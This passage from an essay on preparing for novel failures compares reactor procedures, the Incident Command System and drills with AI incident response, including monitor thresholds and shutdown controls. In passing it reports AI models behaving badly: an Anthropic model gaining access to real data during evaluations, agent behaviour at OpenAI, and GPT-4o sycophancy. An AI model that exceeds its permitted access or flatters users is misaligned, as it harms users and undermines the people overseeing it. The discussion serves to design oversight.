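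Regulators must also decide whether to count a recurring failure once or every time it occurs. Suppose one familiar fault occurs 90 times in a year and ten new faults occur once each. Novel failures then make up 10% of occurrences but 91% of distinct faults, so two agencies could use the same records and reach opposite conclusions about whether companies need more runbooks. The break-even formula concerns the average cost of each failure, so occurrences are the right unit for it.

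Sidhu and colleagues treat how to set alert thresholds as an open problem, because models and attacks change and a more sensitive monitor worsens alert fatigue. The threshold can matter a great deal, for example in a hypothetical service that handles a million conversations a day, ten of them seriously harmful, and has reviewers who can read 200 alerts.

| | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
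|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 9 | 6 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 1,000 | 50 |
| Alerts reviewers can read | 200 of 1,009 | all 56 |
| Harmful conversations found, on average | 1.8 | 6 |

The sensitive monitor flags more harm, but if reviewers pick alerts at random, they find less than a third as much as they would with the less sensitive one. The best threshold will change whenever the model, its users or the number of reviewers changes, so one fixed in a regulation or a five-year plan would soon be wrong. But if a team raises the threshold each time alerts become tiresome, its standard may drift as NASA's did.

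Thresholds do not help with failures that the monitor was not built to measure. Sidhu and colleagues, citing the Microsoft study of generative-AI incidents, therefore want reports from users, researchers and journalists to supplement automatic detection. Some harms are so diffuse that only the people affected can report them. Public databases accept such reports, and one of them, the AI Incident Database, ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more.

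Anthropic's experience suggests that collecting complaints is easier than telling which ones matter. Sidhu and colleagues also note that there is little research on how to help people without technical knowledge make useful reports. They propose monitoring guidelines and a reporting template but do not test whether companies that used them would notice novel failures sooner.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

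Companies can also bind themselves through their own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the dangers of increasingly capable models, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge, so Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It now relies more on published plans for safety work and on reports that assess the risks of its models.

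Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone while less careful ones carry on, the world may end up less safe. A fixed trigger, like a checklist, can also miss dangers that it doesn't list. The earlier policy tied its strictest duties to particular capabilities, chiefly helping people to make weapons of mass destruction and automating AI research. A model that was dangerous in some other way might not have triggered those duties, whereas a report on overall risk can at least cover it.

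Critics who want binding rules object that this exception weakens the promise most when competition is fierce and companies are most tempted to take risks. They can also cite Vaughan's account of Challenger, since a limit set in advance is harder to loosen without anybody noticing.

The threshold from Dekker's double bind, A / (A + F), helps show where the disagreement lies. A is the loss from pausing needlessly, and F is the loss from continuing with inadequate safeguards. If A is 10 and F is 90, a developer should pause once it sees more than a 10% chance that its safeguards are inadequate. If rivals are close behind, A might be 60 for the company, which would raise its threshold to 40%.

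Whether the higher threshold is reasonable depends on who bears the extra 50. If it is only lost revenue, the public would still want a pause at 10%, and a binding pledge would protect the public from the company's self-interest. If a rival with worse safeguards would take the lead, the public bears some of the 50 too, and Anthropic's argument has some merit. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, and the company has an interest in believing that such a rival would take the lead.

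The summer of 2026 provides only limited evidence of how willing AI companies are to pause development. Anthropic paused some of its work after its incidents without a pledge requiring it to, but those pauses were a much smaller sacrifice than halting the development of more capable models.

A law that applied to every developer would weaken the argument from competition because no company would have to stop alone, though developers outside its jurisdiction could continue. California's more modest SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide much of what it contains. Because they can be fined for breaking their own commitments, they have a reason to make fewer of them.

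## Procedures and training designed for unforeseen failures

No regulator or company can list every failure in advance, but engineers can write procedures that depend less on such a list. Some procedures begin with the harm and leave the cause for later. Others specify who is in charge but not what that person must do. Training can also give people practice at responding to surprises. All of these measures have drawbacks, and their supporters often describe the benefits more confidently than the evidence allows.

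### Reactor procedures after Three Mile Island

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that mechanical malfunctions started the accident of 28 March 1979 and that human errors made it much worse. The design of emergency procedures at the time made such errors more likely. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, explains that operators had to diagnose the accident before they knew which steps to follow. Even a correct diagnosis was little help if the equipment the procedure relied on had failed.

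After the accident, the nuclear industry rewrote its procedures around critical safety functions, the few things that keep a reactor safe whatever has gone wrong. Plants designed by the American company Westinghouse use six. Operators must keep the chain reaction under control, cool the core, have somewhere to send its heat, protect the reactor vessel, protect the containment building around it, and maintain the right amount of coolant. They check these functions in order of priority, using a few measurements for each. If one is in danger, they turn to a procedure for restoring it. When they recognise a particular accident, they still use the procedure written for it.

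If the operators at Three Mile Island had been checking whether the core was being cooled, they would have compared the coolant's temperature and pressure as well as reading the misleading gauge, and seen that the water was close to boiling. They could then have kept the emergency cooling running even without knowing that a valve was stuck.

*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a report from the early 1980s, notes that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, so operators using symptom-based guidance may still misread the situation and respond badly. The report recommends tracing possible accidents in advance, with a branch for each thing the operators might do, to check that the guidance leads to the right response. This check requires a list of accidents, so although the guidance may help with an accident that is not on the list, nobody can confirm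 this beforehand.

The simulator study by Roth and colleagues offers some evidence, because its crews had procedures of the newer kind. In one emergency, the plant lost its normal means of removing heat while coolant leaked through a relief valve, the type of valve that had stuck open at Three Mile Island. The procedures gave no guidance on finding the leak, and crews could easily attribute its symptoms to the cooling they were already doing on purpose. Most crews found the leak anyway. But in every version of the emergencies, at least one crew, or roughly 10%, had difficulty identifying and responding to the problem.

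In another version, crews restored the plant's means of removing heat and then returned to their previous procedure, as the rules required. Some of its steps would have undone the repair. The procedure writers had foreseen this, and a background document advised operators to use their judgement. Most crews recognised that they should not follow those steps in this situation.

The new procedures also had gaps. In one of the leaks, the rules for moving between procedures did not always lead crews to a suitable one, even though it existed. Some crews realised they were in an unproductive loop and found another route. No crews in the study used the older procedures, so it can't show how much the new ones helped. It does show that organising procedures by function reduces the need for diagnosis but doesn't remove it.

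The crews also had to investigate the leaks while working quickly through the procedures, which Roth and colleagues considered one of the hardest parts of those emergencies. An operator who has to protect the plant and find the fault at the same time may do both more slowly.

### Rollback, traffic limits and shutdown

An AI company could organise its emergency runbook in the same way. The first page would list a few functions to protect, such as keeping dangerous answers from users, keeping the model within its permissions, and ensuring that staff can stop it. An engineer who saw one of these in danger would act before she knew the cause, choosing from three broad options.

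| Response | How it limits harm | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | Loses every improvement made since | The earlier version has the same fault, or the fault is outside the model |
| Traffic limit | Exposes fewer people to the fault | Turns away legitimate users | A single request can do serious harm |
| Shutdown | Stops all use of the model | Everyone loses the service | The harm is already done, or continues elsewhere |

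Rollback ended the GPT-4o sycophancy episode, but it would not have worked if the older version had been just as sycophantic. Suppose an AI medical assistant has been recommending the wrong dose of a rare drug since January, and somebody notices in June, the day after an update. The engineers restore the May version, and the errors continue. They have lost time, and they may wrongly conclude that the model is not to blame, since changing it made no difference.

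Restoring an older version may also bring back a problem that engineers have since fixed, such as a security flaw, much as the reactor crews' earlier procedure would have undone their repair. A company can reduce both risks by keeping a list of known faults in each version it might restore. The runbook can also set a time limit, such as 15 minutes. If harmful answers have not become less frequent by then, the engineer should stop assuming that the latest release caused them and try something else.

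A traffic limit reduces harm while a company investigates a failure. If a service handles a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, 100 conversations a day are harmful. Cutting traffic to 10% reduces that to 10, but the company turns away 9,999 harmless conversations for each harmful one it prevents. That is reasonable if the model is encouraging suicide, but not if it is recommending films that users find dull. A limit also does little to stop an AI agent that has obtained a password, because a single agent may be able to do all the damage.

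Shutdown works on the widest range of faults, but it can't undo what has already happened. Anthropic prevented further intrusions when it halted its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, but one of its models had already gained access to real data. Only precautions taken before the failure can help with irreversible harm. For instance, engineers can keep a model off real networks or require a person's approval before it deletes anything.

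A shutdown may also be dangerous. A hospital that uses an assistant to sort urgent messages needs staff who can sort them without it. As Bainbridge warned, staff will lose that skill unless they practise, so the hospital sometimes has to run without the assistant, which is slower and more expensive.

Sometimes operators need to switch off a safeguard. *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, discusses a 2025 failure that began in software that protects websites from malicious bots. The author thinks that in a reliable system, protective software often causes the worst surprises, although it prevents far more trouble than it causes.

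Another post on the blog, *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage*, describes a failure at Amazon's cloud service a few weeks earlier. Software accidentally deleted the records that computers use to find one of Amazon's databases. Engineers restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but full recovery took another twelve and a half hours. Amazon had no recovery procedure for one part of the failure, so its engineers had to improvise.

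Meanwhile, automatic health checks were wrongly marking healthy servers as faulty and removing them from service, which left some customers without enough capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers manually disabled the automatic removal. The servers returned to service, and the connection errors ended.

A manual switch like this is useful for many failures, but the engineers had to know the system well enough to tell that the safeguard was wrong. If the servers had been faulty, using the switch would have sent customers to broken machines. The post therefore recommends paying for engineers' expertise as well as for extra controls, though one successful case can't show how much the expertise and the controls each contributed.

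### Fixed roles and freedom to improvise

Novel failures often require people who have never worked together to cooperate. American fire services faced this problem when many agencies fought the same wildfires in Southern California. Chang (2015), in *An Analysis of the Incident Command System*, explains that the agencies lacked common terms, adequate radio communications and a way of agreeing on priorities. They developed the Incident Command System in response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government required state and local authorities to use the system to receive federal preparedness funding.

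The system has the same structure at every incident. One person takes command and others fill standard roles such as operations, planning and logistics, so even strangers know who reports to whom. That might have helped the crew at Mann Gulch. The structure doesn't specify how to deal with the emergency itself.

Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied how a fire department used the Incident Command System and concluded that this highly bureaucratic system could produce flexible and reliable organisations. Commanders add roles as an incident grows and drop them as it shrinks. People change roles, and decisions can pass to someone with more relevant experience. Firefighters may also adapt their tools and depart from rules within limits that everyone understands, provided they keep one another informed.

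This challenges Perrow, who thought such a combination impossible. But Bigley and Roberts studied one fire department, with no comparison group, and fires are its ordinary work.

In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre examined nine disasters and found that the Incident Command System works best when its users already form a community and the demands are routine for them. It may therefore help least with the most unfamiliar emergencies. They also doubted that the US government's plan to use it for every kind of disaster would work as intended.

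Chang thinks the two sides disagree partly because they look at different events. Supporters tend to describe small or routine incidents, while critics cite disasters on the scale of hurricanes Andrew and Katrina. He analysed two official documents and three training courses and interviewed 28 people. He found that the system has both rigid and flexible elements, and identified nine decisions that make it more rigid or more flexible. One is whether a single commander takes charge or several agencies share command. Two organisations could therefore both claim to use the system and respond very differently. Chang, a former fire officer, warns that he may favour the system's rigid elements.

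Many software companies have borrowed the idea of an incident commander. For an AI company, fixed roles like this one could save time when an incident involves engineers, lawyers and outside partners who don't know one another. But fixed roles help only after somebody has recognised that a response is needed. In early July 2026, the leaders of OpenAI's response had not yet grasped how serious the agents' behaviour was, and a commander with the same understanding would have coordinated the same repairs.

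It might help to have someone who takes no part in the repairs keep a list of facts that the current explanation doesn't account for, and read it out every half hour. In a team of six that already has a commander and someone to handle communications, this would reduce the number of people working on the fault from four to three.

Chang reports that researchers who reviewed eight disasters thought information was lost whenever one officer handed command to another. The same could easily happen in an AI incident that lasts weeks and passes through several on-call shifts.

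### Drills and deliberate faults

Many software companies test their systems by causing failures on purpose, a practice called fault injection or chaos engineering. Netflix made it famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's servers at random to test whether films keep playing. It runs during working hours so that engineers are available to fix any weakness it exposes.

Fault injection produces good evidence about the faults that engineers inject. They can measure how many requests failed, how soon an alert fired and whether rollback worked. Checking rollback this way would have exposed the broken rollbacks that Mace describes. Supporters also claim that regular practice makes engineers better at handling failures unlike any they have rehearsed. That is much harder to establish, because companies with ambitious testing programmes also tend to have skilled engineers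 and plenty of spare servers, which could also explain any success in recovering from surprises.

The best support for the broader claim is the Dutch simulator experiment, in which varied practice helped pilots handle an unfamiliar combination of failures. Unannounced drills might help engineers for a similar reason, because the engineers have to recognise the problem as well as fix it. But varied practice did not measurably help the pilots with an unrelated fault.

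Engineers can inject only faults that somebody has imagined, but they can create some novel failures by combining those faults. A list of 30 faults gives 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, far more than anyone could write runbooks for. The reactor emergency with the leaking valve was a combination of this kind.

Drills could also include misleading coincidences and intermittent symptoms, since a drill with one clear fault and steady symptoms would have been poor preparation for the 2025 Cloudflare outage. During that outage, the company's public status page failed for an unrelated reason, although it ran on separate systems. The main fault also came and went, which is unusual for an internal error. Some engineers therefore suspected an attack, especially as there had been several recently.

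For AI services, drills should test whether anyone notices a problem, because a faulty model may trigger no error messages. A company could secretly give its reviewers a version trained to flatter people and see how many object. It could also corrupt 1% of the answers in a copy that only its staff use, and measure how long it takes someone to report the problem.

Drills on a live service affect real customers. If a service handles a million requests an hour and engineers make 20% of the requests in 1% of its traffic fail for ten minutes, about 333 requests will fail. Finding a serious weakness may justify those failures, but not if the requests come from an emergency ward.

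Frequent drills could also teach people to assume that an alarm is only a test. A similar assumption may explain why OpenAI's responders let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June 2026. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring responders to treat every alarm as real until the person running the drill confirms that it is a drill. Even then, a drill may hide a real fault that begins at the same time.

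### Authority to stop a launch

The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off could not stop its launch. A company could give such testers the authority to do so. This would make use of observations that don't fit any item on a checklist, but it would also delay some sound updates.

Mentioning the authority in a document isn't enough. In one of the emergencies studied by Roth and colleagues, a written caution gave crews discretion to start a safety system if conditions in the plant "degraded". Most crews did not recognise this discretion, and few showed signs of weighing the advantages against the risks. The majority let conditions get worse until the procedures gave more explicit guidance.

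This is some of the best evidence that people used to precise instructions may wait for instructions even when the rules allow them to act. It doesn't prove that the instructions caused the delay. Starting the system could have slowed the recovery of the plant's means of removing heat, so crews without written procedures might have hesitated too.

A launch policy should therefore name the people who may stop a launch, explicitly allow them to do so without a measurement, and protect them if they turn out to be wrong. Otherwise they will wait for more evidence, as Dekker's double bind predicts.

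Whether testers' authority to stop an update is worth having depends on how often serious faults occur and how much each stop costs. Suppose that testers object to half of seriously faulty updates and 10% of sound ones, and that releasing a faulty update costs the company $1 million.

| | 1 update in 50 is faulty | 1 update in 500 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stops for each faulty update stopped | about 10 | about 100 |
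| Cost of needless stops at $20,000 each | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Cost of needless stops at $5,000 each | $50,000 | $500,000 |

If one update in 50 is faulty, the company spends about $200,000 on needless delays to prevent a $1 million failure. If only one in 500 is faulty, it spends twice as much as it saves. Shorter stops, costing $5,000 each, would make the authority worthwhile even at that rate.

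This assumes the team finds the fault after each justified stop. If it finds the fault only half the time, the average saving falls to $500,000, and even the short stops barely cover their cost when one update in 500 is faulty. Very short stops may also leave too little time to find anything. A tester's dislike of a model's tone is a much vaguer clue than a failed test, so someone has to turn the complaint into questions the team can investigate.

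Toyota keeps stops on its assembly lines short. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line halts only if they can't solve the problem within a set time. An AI company could similarly have a senior engineer spend half a day on a tester's objection and extend the delay only if the engineer couldn't explain what prompted it.

A company that reviews only its failures will probably undervalue this kind of discretion. Barshi (2023), in *Operations. A Wholistic View*, illustrates this with aviation figures. There were 388 accidents in about 244 million jet departures between 2007 and 2016. If human error contributed to 80% of those accidents, that would be about 310. But pilots also deal with malfunctions on about 20% of normal flights, which would be nearly 49 million in the same period.

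These figures show how one-sided a record of accidents is, although many of the malfunctions were presumably minor, so the figures don't mean that pilots prevented 49 million accidents. An AI company could avoid a similarly one-sided record by recording every objection, including those it overruled, and checking later which were right.

### When the generic response becomes a routine

A sceptic could object that all these measures will become routine. Engineers will roll back without thinking, recognise the usual drills and leave any concerns to the incident commander. The organisation will then be more confident but no better prepared than before.

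This may have happened to the Incident Command System. According to *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* (2015), the system's creators intended it for severe wildfires, but fire services developed it on increasingly routine ones, and critical management functions atrophied. The article emphasises long-range planning and projecting how an incident will develop. Firefighters can often manage a familiar fire without much of either, but they need both when a fire stops behaving as expected.

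One reply is that some of these actions ought to be routine. An engineer who has performed a rollback 50 times will do it quickly at three in the morning and is less likely to make a mistake. But she may also assume it has worked. A time limit and a direct measure of harm guard against this, provided the measure isn't just the error rate.

A company can also keep changing its drills by having people from outside the team write them and using each one only once. The standard response should fail in some drills. If rollback made no difference in one drill out of five, engineers would still have good reason to try it first, but they would be used to looking for other explanations. Writing such drills takes time, and a team that faced too many might hesitate over a rollback that would have ended an ordinary incident in minutes.

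Changing the drills works only if somebody checks that they still surprise people. After each drill, a company could ask engineers when they first guessed what was wrong and whether they had recognised it from an earlier drill. Otherwise, the company couldn't tell whether faster times meant that the engineers were getting better at diagnosis or only that they had learned how the drills worked.

The objection is strongest against companies that expect generic procedures to replace an understanding of the system. The reactor crews had procedures organised by function, but they still had to decide whether a reading came from a fault or from something they had done, and some got it wrong. Roth and colleagues suggest explicitly training operators to explain what a plant is doing and plan a response, and designing displays that help them do so. For an on-call engineer, that could mean spending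 part of each week working out why the service behaved as it did, even when nothing had gone wrong. This would leave less time for other work, and the benefit would be hard to measure until something new failed.
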